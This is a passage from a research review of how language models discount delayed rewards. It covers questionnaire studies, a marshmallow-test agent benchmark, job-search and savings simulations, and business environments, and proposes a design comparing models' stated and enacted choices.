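To test whether a model's answers match its behaviour, a researcher should present the same choice in the same words in two versions, and vary only whether the outcome happens. For example, the model might choose between some number of points now and 100 points in 10 steps. In the described version, nothing happens after the model chooses. In the played version, the environment then runs the steps and delivers the points.

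The points should have the same stated use in both versions. For example, the model could spend them on hints for a puzzle at the step when they arrive, after which they would expire. The model then couldn't save them, much as participants in the candy experiment couldn't save their M&Ms. The instructions should not tell the model to maximise its total, since that would determine its choice.

The played version needs some forced trials first, like those in Lagorio and Madden's experiment, so that the model receives both rewards before it chooses freely. Every trial should last 10 steps whichever option the model picks, so that taking the sooner reward doesn't bring the next choice sooner. In both versions, the researcher should ask the model when each reward would arrive and include some choices with an obvious answer, such as 60 points now or 50 in 10 steps. Swapping the order of the options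 in half the runs, as Fish and colleagues did, guards against a preference for whichever is listed first.

The described and played versions should also run in separate contexts, or the model could read its earlier answers and repeat them. Madden and colleagues couldn't rule out that their students repeated earlier answers, but a researcher testing a model can start a new context for every measured choice.

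This also makes it practical to test each amount many times instead of using a staircase, in which one random mistake can spoil the result. Suppose a model's true indifference point is 85 and the first question offers 50 now or 100 later. If the model takes the 50 by mistake, every later offer will be below 50, and the staircase will end near 50 even if the model makes no more mistakes.

Repeating each amount 20 times gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points near the indifference point, so the researcher may need more runs. Yechiam and Tarabeih treated each session with a model as similar to one participant. This is reasonable for measuring one model precisely, but a thousand runs of the same model don't show how other models would choose.

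Even with these precautions, the model's context is longer in the played version because it includes a record of the forced trials. That record alone could affect its choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that models chose differently between gambles when given lists of past outcomes instead of stated odds.

To test for this, the researcher could copy the record from a played run into a third version and tell the model that its choice won't be carried out. For a model with fixed weights, the copied record can be exactly the same text as the record of its own run, and the same text gives the same probabilities. This wouldn't work with people, because reading about someone else's wait is different from waiting. If the model's choices still differ between the played and copied versions, the difference must come from what the researcher told it about whether the steps would run.

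### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In the described version, a model is indifferent between 60 points now and 100 points in 10 steps. In the played version, it is indifferent between 85 points now and the same 100. Rearranging the hyperbolic formula gives k = (A/V − 1)/D, so:

Described: k = (100/60 − 1)/10 = 0.067 per step

Played: k = (100/85 − 1)/10 = 0.018 per step

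The stated discount rate is almost four times the rate calculated from the model's choices in the environment. A reward loses half its value after 15 steps according to the model's answers, but after about 57 according to its behaviour. Offered 70 points now, the model would usually say it would take them, but in the environment it would usually wait for the 100. This would be good evidence that its answers underestimate its willingness to wait in that environment.

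The gap wouldn't show why the answers were wrong. The model may have given a typical human answer in the described version, or the forced trials may have removed its doubts about whether the 100 points would arrive. Its context would also contain many "wait" actions from those trials, which may have made it more likely to choose "wait" again. The gap also wouldn't show that the model had lied, since it may have been unable to predict its own behaviour.

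The researcher also can't yet call 0.018 the model's true discount rate, because they have tested only one delay. If the hyperbolic formula is right, the model should be indifferent between about 74 points now and 100 in 20 steps. If its indifference point at 20 steps is still 85, it is subtracting a fixed amount from any delayed reward, and a rate per step is the wrong description. Neither result would show how the model would choose between dollars now and dollars next year on behalf of a user.

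If the two indifference points had instead been 84 and 85, the researcher would still need an equivalence test to conclude that the model's answers matched its behaviour.

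## How language models answer discounting questions

Most evidence on patience in language models comes from questionnaires about hypothetical money. A model's answers can match its behaviour only if they are consistent with each other. Several recent models answer consistently within a single test, but how patient they appear still depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

### Early models

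The first studies found models more impatient than people. Goli and Singh (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 very impatient. GPT-3.5's choices also hardly changed with the interest rate offered, so they revealed little about how it traded money against time. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested models with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and all of them discounted more steeply than people do.

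*Utility Engineering* (2025) examined the shape of models' discount curves. Its researchers offered models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the later sum that each model valued as much as the $1,000. If that sum was $2,000 at 12 months, the model valued money 12 months away at half its face value. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's values closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly, and the hyperbola fitted better in larger models. The researchers excluded models without a consistent curve from their main analysis, so this result may not hold for models in general.

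They also inferred from the hyperbolic shape that larger models give considerable weight to the future. This doesn't follow, because hyperbolic discounting can be steep. With a hyperbolic k of 0.5 per month, money 60 months away keeps about 3 percent of its value, compared with about 55 percent at an exponential rate of 1 percent per month.

### One hundred dollars now or more later

The most thorough questionnaire so far is part of *EconEvals*. For the February 2026 version, Fish and colleagues tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and asked it to explain its choice. The later sum ranged from $100.10 to $105 after one month, $100.50 to $115 after six months, $101 to $120 after a year, and $111 to $250 after five years. Each model answered each of the 240 offers 20 times,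 making 4,800 choices.

Fish and colleagues summarised these choices as an annual interest rate, which they call the litmus score. A chooser who applies an interest rate r should switch to the later payment once it exceeds 100 · e^(rT) dollars, where T is the delay in years. At 5 percent, this threshold is $105.13 for a one-year delay and $128.40 for five years. On a graph of how often the chooser accepts each later sum, the line jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The researchers plotted the model's actual choices on the same graph, tried rates from 0 to 20 percent, and chose the rate that gave the smallest area between the two lines.

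The reliability score is 1 minus that area's share of the whole graph. Suppose a model always refuses less than $104 in a year, always accepts more than $108, and accepts steadily more often in between. The best step is at $106, which gives a rate of 5.8 percent and a reliability of about 0.95. A model that accepted at random half the time would score 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway between guessing and perfect consistency. The score also depends on which sums the researchers test. If they had stopped at $110, the same model would have scored 0.89, because the test would have included fewer offers that the model always accepts.

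A model that always took the later payment would have a perfect reliability score and an implied rate near zero, even if it were just picking the larger number. The competency test, in which the model has to apply a given interest rate, helps to catch this. The researchers used rates from 1 to 20 percent and offered sums just above and below the correct switching point. All 15 models they tested this way chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time. (Google had withdrawn Gemini 1.5 Pro by then.)

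| | Overall rate | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
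| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
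| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 |

Newer models tended to be more reliable. Fourteen of the 16 models had overall discount rates between 3.8 and 7.5 percent, whereas the people in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment discounted money at 40 to 140 percent a year.

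These low rates may reflect financial knowledge more than patience, since most are close to the interest rates an ordinary saver or borrower might face. To check, a researcher could tell the model that the user's bank pays 10 percent on savings. If the switching point then moved to 10 percent, the model was probably already comparing the offer with a bank account.

### Higher rates over one month

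For nine of the 16 models, the implied discount rate was highest for the one-month delay. GPT-4o's one-month rate was 12.7 percent, about twice its rate for longer delays. This pattern could be hyperbolic discounting, as *Utility Engineering* suggests. It could also reflect the trouble of dealing with any later payment, however short the delay, as Fish and colleagues propose.

In dollars, the difference is small. GPT-4o's one-month rate means that it switched from $100 now to the later reward when that reward reached about $101.06. A hyperbola through this point would put the switch at $106.40 for six months and about $164 for five years, but GPT-4o switched at about $103.25 and $135. A fixed charge of 55 cents for any delay, plus 6 percent interest, comes much closer to the switching points at all four delays. In this test, GPT-4o's higher one-month rate looks more like the effect of a small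 fixed charge than of a steep discount curve.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanations also mention costs of this kind. In one of 20 trials, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It wrote that the user might have an emergency, that the payer might default, and that keeping track of the payment for a month would cost most users more than $5. A researcher who saw only the choice would attribute it to impatience.

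### Thirty-six names

Fish and colleagues told six of the models the user's name to see whether small changes to the prompt would alter the results. They used 36 names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, taken from an experiment on discrimination in hiring. Differences between models accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in implied interest rates, and differences between names for 0.3 percent. The paper gives the delay as one month in one place and one year in another, but the rates match the one-year results.

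The only significant difference between groups came from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose average rate was 13.0 percent for women's names and 12.3 percent for men's. The researchers made 12 comparisons, testing race and sex in each of six models. If names had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one comparison would be significant at the 5 percent level about 46 percent of the time. The result therefore needs repeating before anyone concludes that the model treats women as less patient.

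The check shows that changing a name, an irrelevant detail, doesn't affect the models' discount rates. Other studies made larger changes, to the sums, the answer format or the role the model was playing.

### Identical scores on the Kirby questionnaire

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the 27 Kirby questions to four models. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day. The larger Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model each had a rate of 0.0016. The human controls in Kirby's 1999 study had a rate of 0.013, about five to eight times the models' rates.

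The three models may differ in patience even though their scores are identical. On the questionnaire's coarse scale, any consistent chooser with a k between 0.001 and 0.0025 scores 0.0016. Such a chooser takes $22 today over $25 in 136 days, but waits 80 days for $30 instead of taking $25 today. For this chooser, a reward could lose half its value in anywhere from 400 to 1,000 days. All three models also had a consistency of 93 percent, or 25 answers out of 27, so any two of them could still disagree on up to four questions.

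The models look patient compared with people, but not compared with the rates that Fish and colleagues found. The models' k of 0.0016 per day equals about 58 percent a year in simple interest. Someone who applied a 5 percent interest rate would wait in all 27 questions and score 0.00016, a tenth of the models' score. In Fish and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro would usually have a user wait six months for an extra $3 on $100. Someone with a Kirby score of 0.0016 would take $22 now over $25 in four and a half months.

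The two tests used different sums and wording, and possibly different model versions. Fish and colleagues also asked for an explanation with each choice, while the Kirby scores come from direct answers. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters, but together they make it risky to call a model "patient" without naming the test.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also had the two Qwen models answer as heroin addicts. This raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both models, not far from the twofold difference between addicts and controls in Kirby's study. But neighbouring scores on the Kirby scale differ by a factor of about 2.5, so the increase is less than one step and could come from a few changed answers.

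### Searching for the switching point

For a finer measure, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the immediate sum and the delay from each Kirby question and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one. They halved the range after each answer until they found where the model switched between the two sums. Qwen3-4B had a switching point in 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, about seven times its Kirby score and somewhat higher than the human controls' k. The model was therefore much more patient than people by its Kirby score but slightly less patient by this method.

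Qwen3-8B had a switching point in only eight of the 27 questions. A search can fail to find one because the model takes the immediate sum even when the later one is 20 times larger, or because it waits even when waiting earns nothing. An average over only the questions with a switching point leaves out both kinds of extreme answer, so it is a poor measure of the model's choices as a whole.

The researchers then had the models write out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). With Qwen3-4B, this cut the number of switching points from 26 to 10, because the model kept writing that money today gives "immediate access" and then choosing it. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k of at least 2.7 per day. At that rate, money loses half its value in less than nine hours. With Qwen3-8B, reasoning raised the number of switching points from 8 to 12.

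When Qwen3-8B reasoned in the role of a heroin addict, it chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 original questions. It wrote that waiting might help it "stay focused on my recovery", and it even chose to receive $54 in 117 days rather than immediately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model was drawing on writing about recovery, in which people praise self-control.

The written reasoning didn't always match the answer, either. In the addict role, Qwen3-4B argued for taking $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. In another question, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose the later sum when it rose to $925, after giving almost the same argument for taking the $47. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat such one-dollar switches as a sign that the model has no coherent preference. The mismatch between the argument and the answer is stronger evidence for this than the size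 of the step. A search that keeps halving the range will end on two neighbouring sums even if the model answers erratically around them, so a one-dollar step is weak evidence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues would have needed to repeat both questions many times, as Fish and colleagues did, to see whether the switch was real.

### Instructions and answer formats

Of the 12 models that Mazyaki and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini responded strongly to instructions to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The other ten responded much less or not at all. Each model saw a list of eight choices and had to give the number of the first one in which it would switch to the later payment. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time. GPT-4o's answers were scattered, and it tended to discount more steeply when the prompt told it to be future-oriented. Telling a model that it was a person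 living in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference to any model's answers.

The scattered answers that led Mazyaki and colleagues to liken models such as GPT-4o to random number generators probably reflect the question format more than GPT-4o's attitude to waiting. Fish and colleagues tested the same release of GPT-4o, from November 2024, and found a reliability of 0.87 and a competency of 0.98. They presented one choice at a time and let the model explain its answers, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues required it to work through eight choices at once and reply with only a number.

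Asking for one number also hides inconsistency, such as waiting for 20 cents when the alternative is 18 cents but not when it is 17. The sums were too coarse to distinguish between patient choosers. Anyone who discounts at less than about 67 percent a year should wait four weeks for 20 cents instead of taking 19 cents now, and every model in Fish and colleagues' table has a rate well below that.

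*Sparks of Rationality* used separate choices, which can reveal inconsistency. It set the later payment at about $25, $55 or $85, varied the sooner payment and the delay, and recorded how often each model chose the later payment. Several models did not consistently choose it more often when the terms for waiting improved, even after being steered towards sadness, one of the emotions studied. Models had to answer each question by choosing one option in a fixed template, so the answer format may again explain part of the contrast with Fish and colleagues' orderly results.

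Researchers can also change a model's answers without changing the prompt. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of a version of Qwen3-4B, which raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. Adding the pattern more strongly made the model's writing worse.

### Rewards that arrive too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues' deadline test offers a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time. The right answer is therefore the same for patient and impatient choosers, so a model's time preference can't explain a wrong one.

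The researchers gave 30 models 960 prompts, covering every combination of ten time conditions (from no deadline to 50 years), three sizes of the larger reward, eight scenarios, two ways of labelling the options and both orders. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the main model they studied, chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 percent of the time when it couldn't arrive by the deadline.

With a two-year deadline, swapping the order of the options changed the model's answer in every pair of prompts. With one-year and five-year deadlines, it changed the answer in 94 percent of pairs. These changes were too consistent to be ordinary indecision. With no deadline, the model gave the same answer in both orders 92 percent of the time, so testing only that simpler question would have suggested that the order hardly mattered.

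The original Qwen3-4B chose correctly 24 percent of the time, worse than guessing, mostly because it picked the larger sum. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were correct every time, and a few other commercial models scored at least 95 percent.

A model can get a perfect score by using a shortcut. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Claude models' choices resembled a rule of taking the sooner option whenever the deadline was under ten years. Because the larger reward always arrived after ten years, this rule gives the right answer for every deadline from one to five years. Moving the larger reward to three years would help reveal the shortcut. With a five-year deadline, a model following the rule would still take the $20,000, even though the larger reward would arrive in time.

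### When answers amount to a preference

Economists call a pattern of choices a preference if the choices are consistent with one another, even if the chooser has no good reason for them. By this standard, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus express a time preference in Fish and colleagues' test. Each switches from the sooner reward to the later one at nearly the same interest rate for every delay (4.7 to 5.4 percent for GPT-5 and 5.1 to 5.8 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus), and each can apply a different rate when told to. Qwen3-4B doesn't meet the standard, because its discount rate changes sevenfold depending on the method used to measure it, and its reasoning sometimes contradicts its choice.

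It would be too strict to require a model to have the same discount rate in every format, since people don't either. Lukinova and colleagues' students discounted far more steeply over seconds than over days, but those who were impatient in one task also tended to be impatient in the other. A similar test for models would be whether the less patient models in one format are also less patient in another. The studies so far have too few models in common to check this. Fish and colleagues treat their scores mainly as a way to rank models, and leave open whether an implied rate of, say, 5 percent carries over to other settings.

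A model may answer very consistently because it follows a rule about money that has nothing to do with waiting. If it compares every offer with a savings account, its answers will imply a precise interest rate, but the rule doesn't apply to a choice between 60 points now and 100 points in ten steps. To compare a model's answers with its behaviour, a researcher therefore needs consistent answers about the same rewards and delays that the environment will use.

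The answers also have to vary less than the difference the researcher hopes to find. In the invented example from the previous section, a model was indifferent at 60 points when the delay was only described and at 85 when it happened. If asking the model to explain its choice also moved the figure for the described delay from 60 to 85, the wording of the question could account for the entire gap between the model's answers and its behaviour.

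## How language models act when steps pass and rewards arrive

Researchers have also put language models in environments where they can hold out for a larger reward, turn down an offer in the hope of a better one, or spend money now to avoid losing more later. In most of these environments, unlike in a questionnaire, a model's choice changes what happens next. But none of these environments measures patience well yet. A model may take the sooner reward because it is playing a child or has planned badly, or wait because it recognises a famous test.

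### Twenty minutes with a marshmallow

The environment closest to a human waiting task is a version of the marshmallow test. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google. The agent has one marshmallow, which it can eat at any time, and will get two if it waits 20 minutes. The program goes through the minutes one by one:

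1. It tells the agent how many minutes have passed and shows it its earlier choices. In half the conditions, it also shows what the other agents in the group did.
2. The agent writes down its thoughts and can put a limited number of questions to itself.
3. The agent answers "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow".
4. If the agent eats, the program records a reward of 1 and ends its run. If it waits, the next minute begins. An agent that never eats gets a reward of 2.

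The program announces the minutes without letting them pass, so the next one begins as soon as the agents have answered.

Manakina and colleagues varied whether agents could see each other's choices and whether self-questioning was required or optional. They also varied the agents' personas by age (child, adult, senior or unspecified) and attitude to sweets (craving, liking, neutral or unspecified). They ran each of the 64 combinations 300 times, for a total of 19,200 runs.

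Of the agents, 12.5 percent ate the marshmallow at the first opportunity, 11.6 percent ate it later, and 75.9 percent waited to the end. An agent that waited at its first decision had, on average, less than a 1 percent chance of eating in each later minute.

Personas had by far the largest effect. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult, and roughly 30 times higher for an agent that craved sweets than for a neutral one. When Manakina and colleagues removed both parts of the persona, almost every agent waited to the end. The overall figure of 75.9 percent therefore depends on the mix of personas they chose and would have been lower if more agents had played children.

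The other factors mattered much less. Of the agents that could see their peers, 75.4 percent waited to the end, compared with 76.3 percent of those that couldn't. Making agents question themselves lowered the share that waited from 77.6 to 74.1 percent, although the researchers had expected it to help.

Manakina and colleagues also report a median time-to-eat of 14.8 minutes. This is best read as the average time agents waited, with those that never ate counted as stopping at the last minute, because the paper reports the same figure for that average. It can't be an ordinary survival median, which is the time by which half the agents have eaten, because only 24.1 percent ever ate.

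### What the marshmallow test implies about patience

An agent that waits prefers 2 points in 20 steps to 1 point now. If it discounts exponentially, 2 × δ²⁰ is greater than 1, so its discount factor δ is at least 0.966 per step. The test can't distinguish an agent whose δ is just above that value from one that doesn't discount at all. To estimate the discount factor, the researchers would have had to vary the final reward or the number of steps.

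Discounting alone can't explain why an agent would wait at first and eat later, just as it can't explain why people give up partway through a wait. At most, it could account for the 12.5 percent that ate immediately, and the personas explain much of that.

The rewards existed only in the program's records. The agent couldn't spend its points, and its run was over when it received them. It did go through the delay step by step rather than only read about it, choosing "I wait" again and again with its earlier answers in view. But it gave up nothing by waiting, since it had no other use for those steps.

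The fact that agents without personas almost always waited is therefore weak evidence of patience. An agent would also wait if it simply preferred two marshmallows to one, or if it had learned from accounts of the original experiment that waiting counts as success. The rules offered two marshmallows "if you can wait", and this wording may also have encouraged waiting. Manakina and colleagues did not test a disguised version with a different reward and story, which could have shown how much the model's familiarity with the test mattered.

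### The marshmallow test on eight models

A companion paper, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), extended the test to eight models and 84,540 runs. On average, 82.4 percent of agents waited to the end and 6.2 percent ate at once. As in the first paper, nearly all agents waited when the personas were removed. Playing a child still had the largest effect, but it multiplied the odds of eating by about 9, compared with 66 in the first paper. Seeing other agents' choices made no significant difference. The number of Gemini agents that ate is so similar in both papers that the second probably includes the runs from the first, so their results are not fully independent.

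GPT-4o-mini hardly ever ate the marshmallow, and Gemini ate it mostly in the first few minutes. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small-2505, ate it early or in the last few minutes. Discounting can't explain the late eating. With two steps left, an agent would prefer one marshmallow now only if its δ were below about 0.71, and an agent that impatient would have eaten at the start.

Bogdanov and colleagues also studied the reasons agents wrote down just before eating. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, sorted 13,780 of these explanations into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' labels on a sample of 200. Craving or impulse accounted for 37 percent of the explanations, and weighing costs against benefits for 34 percent. Only 1.6 percent showed confusion about the rules, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the eating.

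In the last minutes, agents mentioned fatigue or boredom in about 20 percent of their explanations, though nothing in the task could tire a model. Agents playing children wrote mostly about craving, and those playing seniors mostly about costs and benefits. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing how people write about self-control. If so, the explanations are better evidence about the roles than about why the models ate.

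The paper's median time-to-eat of about 17 minutes for the agents that ate is also wrong. More than a third of those agents ate at the first opportunity, and the average wait across all runs, 16.5 minutes, implies that the agents that ate waited at most five minutes on average.

### How turning down a job reveals a discount factor

*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), uses a job-search problem from which δ can be estimated. The problem comes from McCall's 1970 model. An unemployed worker gets one job offer a day. If she accepts, she earns that wage every day forever. If she refuses, she receives unemployment benefit for the day and a new offer the next morning. She knows how wages vary but not what the next offer will be.

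The worker's best policy is to accept any offer above a certain wage, which economists call her reservation wage. A patient worker has a higher reservation wage because she gives more weight to the later days on which she would earn more.

Suppose that wages are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, that she has no income while she searches, and that the lowest wage she will accept is 80. At 80, accepting and searching must be worth the same to her. If she searches, she gives up 80 today. Tomorrow's offer has a one-in-five chance of beating 80, and would beat it by 10 on average, so the expected gain is 2 a day for ever. If tomorrow's offer is worse, she can keep searching, which is worth as much to her as a job at 80. A gain of 2 a day starting tomorrow has a present value of 2δ/(1 − δ), so:

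80 = 2δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ = 80/82, or about 0.976

If she would accept 60, tomorrow's offer has a two-in-five chance of being better, by 20 on average. The expected gain is 8 a day, and δ is 60/68, or about 0.88. The general formula, for a reservation wage w and an unemployment benefit b, is:

w − b = G × δ/(1 − δ)

Here G is the expected gain from one more offer, counting any offer below w as a gain of zero.

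These discount factors are per day, so even a δ of 0.976 means money loses more than half its value in a month. A worker who discounted at 5 percent a year would hold out for a wage of about 98.4, even though finding one would take her two months on average. If a model accepts 80 because it hasn't calculated the value of searching, the formula will make it look extremely impatient.

### Estimates for eight models

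Cook and colleagues report results for eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each prompt gave the unemployment benefit, the average and spread of wages, the chance of dying each day, and one wage offer. The researchers collected each model's answers to a list of offers and looked for a wage at which it switched from refusing to accepting, allowing for some mistakes on either side. They then calculated the δ that would make that wage the right threshold.

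They also disguised the problem, because many models immediately recognised it as McCall's. In one version, the model owned a financial asset that paid a regular dividend and had to decide whether to accept an offer for it. In another, it had an ordinary good to sell.

| | Scenarios with a threshold | Share of these that gave a δ | δ in the job version | δ in the asset version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
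| Gemma 3 | 1,080 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1,030 | 71% | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1,044 | 60% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Phi 4 | 1,029 | 68% | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 758 | 43% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 618 | 44% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 226 | 82% | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 134 | Almost none | – | – |

The last two columns are calculated from Cook and colleagues' regression, for scenarios in which the benefit is no higher than the average wage and the other terms are at their averages. Average estimates for most models and versions were between 0.2 and 0.8.

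Often no discount factor fitted a model's behaviour. If every model faced the same scenarios, there were at least 1,080 of them, and this happened in at least 19 percent for Gemma 3 and at least 75 percent for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. In many cases, the reason was that the model would have accepted a job that paid less than the unemployment benefit. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every job offer.

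When a δ did fit, it was too low to be a believable preference. At Gemma 3's 0.82 per day, the highest in the job version, money a week away keeps only about a quarter of its value. Cook and colleagues suggest that models may be impatient because developers train them to satisfy users quickly. But the prompt told the model to maximise its lifetime income. A model following this instruction would have no reason to discount future wages except for the chance of dying, so a low δ is more likely to reflect poor calculation or a rule of thumb than impatience.

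One such rule is to accept any offer above the average wage. Suppose that wages follow a bell curve with an average of 200 and a standard deviation of 50. At a threshold of 200, the expected gain from one more offer is about 20. The rule then implies a δ of 0.83 if the benefit is 100 and 0.50 if the benefit is 180. The model is no less patient in the second scenario, because patience plays no part in the rule.

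Cook and colleagues' estimates show signs of this problem. For Mistral Small 3.2 and all three Phi 4 models, the estimated δ rose with the average wage and fell with the benefit. A stable discount factor wouldn't depend on either. Estimates for the same model and wording also varied widely between scenarios, typically with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

The disguises changed the results a great deal, but not in the same direction for every model. Gemma 3 and both Mistral Small models looked more patient in the job version than in the asset version, while Phi 4 and OLMo 2 looked less patient. Cook and colleagues suggest that knowledge of McCall's problem could explain the differences, but acknowledge there may be other explanations. A model may also associate selling an asset with different advice from taking a job.

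Personas mattered less than in the marshmallow test. They explained at most about 6 percent of the variation in any model's behaviour, even though some should have suggested different levels of patience.

In the job search, each prompt described a single day, and the researchers apparently asked about each wage separately. If so, the model got no new offer after refusing one and no wages after accepting one. Cook and colleagues call the choices "revealed", but they are hypothetical under the stricter standard that Wang and colleagues set. A program could easily carry out the choices by paying the benefit after each refusal and sending the next offer.

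### Following a model's savings advice for life

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) built a simulation in which earlier choices do affect later years. They asked 1,000 American adults to write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing, and kept the prompts from 952 of them. For each year of a simulated person's life, a program chose a prompt from someone of similar age, income and employment, and replaced the financial details with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 gave advice, a second model converted it into amounts, and the simulated person followed it. Any savings carried over to the next year.

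The advice implied an unusually high discount factor, the opposite of what Cook and colleagues found. The two results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but both may reflect rules of thumb more than patience. GPT-5.2 often recommended round-number savings rates and fixed rules for withdrawing money in retirement. Its advice left retired people with more money than economic theory recommends, and had people cut spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings. If a retired woman spends very little only because she follows a withdrawal rule, an economist who fits a discount factor to her spending will still conclude that she is patient.

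The model relied less on these rules when a more structured prompt gave further financial details and mentioned life-cycle planning, so its advice depended partly on how people asked. Only the simulated person gained or lost money. GPT-5.2 answered each query with no memory of earlier ones, so it never learned from the results of its advice.

### Running a business

In other environments, an agent's money affects what it can do next. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put 16 models in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler. Each run lasted 90 simulated days, and the agent could take up to 60 actions a day. Each day started with a new conversation, but the agent could read its earlier notes and the business records.

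Some decisions in this environment are real intertemporal choices, in which the agent must weigh keeping money now against keeping a customer's later orders. In two-thirds of the tasks, a restaurant that receives too little produce orders less for weeks afterwards. The agent can prevent this by authorising emergency purchases, but these cost about 2.5 times the normal wholesale price and use up cash that it needs for stock.

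Only three of the 16 models made more money on average than a simple fixed buying rule. Agents that left their customers short might have been impatient, but their notes often suggest they hadn't noticed that this reduced later orders, in which case they couldn't have been discounting the loss. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs by nine models in which customers reacted to short deliveries. The agent wrote in only 69 of them that its own short deliveries had caused orders to fall.

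Even agents that noticed the problem often failed to act. The agent both wrote down the link and protected all its customers within three days in only 12 of the 323 runs. Impatience could explain some of these failures, since emergency purchases are expensive immediately and pay off later. It is a less convincing explanation for the agents' mistakes with ordinary stock. In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had run short and written that it should order more, but it raised its orders in only eight of them. When the researchers replayed these cases with the extra orders, the business did better.

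In a person, failing to carry out a plan like this might be a sign of present bias. But the agents started each morning with a new conversation, so the plan may simply not have carried over from the notes to the order form. A researcher could test for present bias by changing how soon the extra stock pays off while keeping its total benefit the same.

Bansal and colleagues gave agents the same business with and without customers who reacted to short deliveries. Everything the agents could see on the first day was the same in both versions. After the first two weeks, the share of orders that agents protected rose by only 1.5 percentage points more when customers reacted than when they did not, and no model showed a clear difference. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had already protected all or nearly all of their orders by then, so they had little room to improve. Most agents adjusted little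 to a delayed penalty, but the comparison does not show how they would trade a larger penalty against a longer delay.

Other business environments are even harder to interpret as tests of patience. *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to build up a company's cash, shortened its simulation from 500 days to 50. The agents should have done better if their main problem had been neglecting the distant future, but every model tested still ended with less cash than it started with. The shorter simulation isn't a clean test, because it also gave investments less time to pay off, but it shows that the agents struggled with short-term goals too.

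In *SidConArena* (2026), a trading and production game, agents often failed to invest early in assets that would have produced more later. The game rewards only the final position, so an agent doesn't get an earlier reward by saving its resources in the first few turns. Bad planning is therefore a better explanation than impatience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used forced choices between two described options partly because such choices separate preference from effort, attention and planning.

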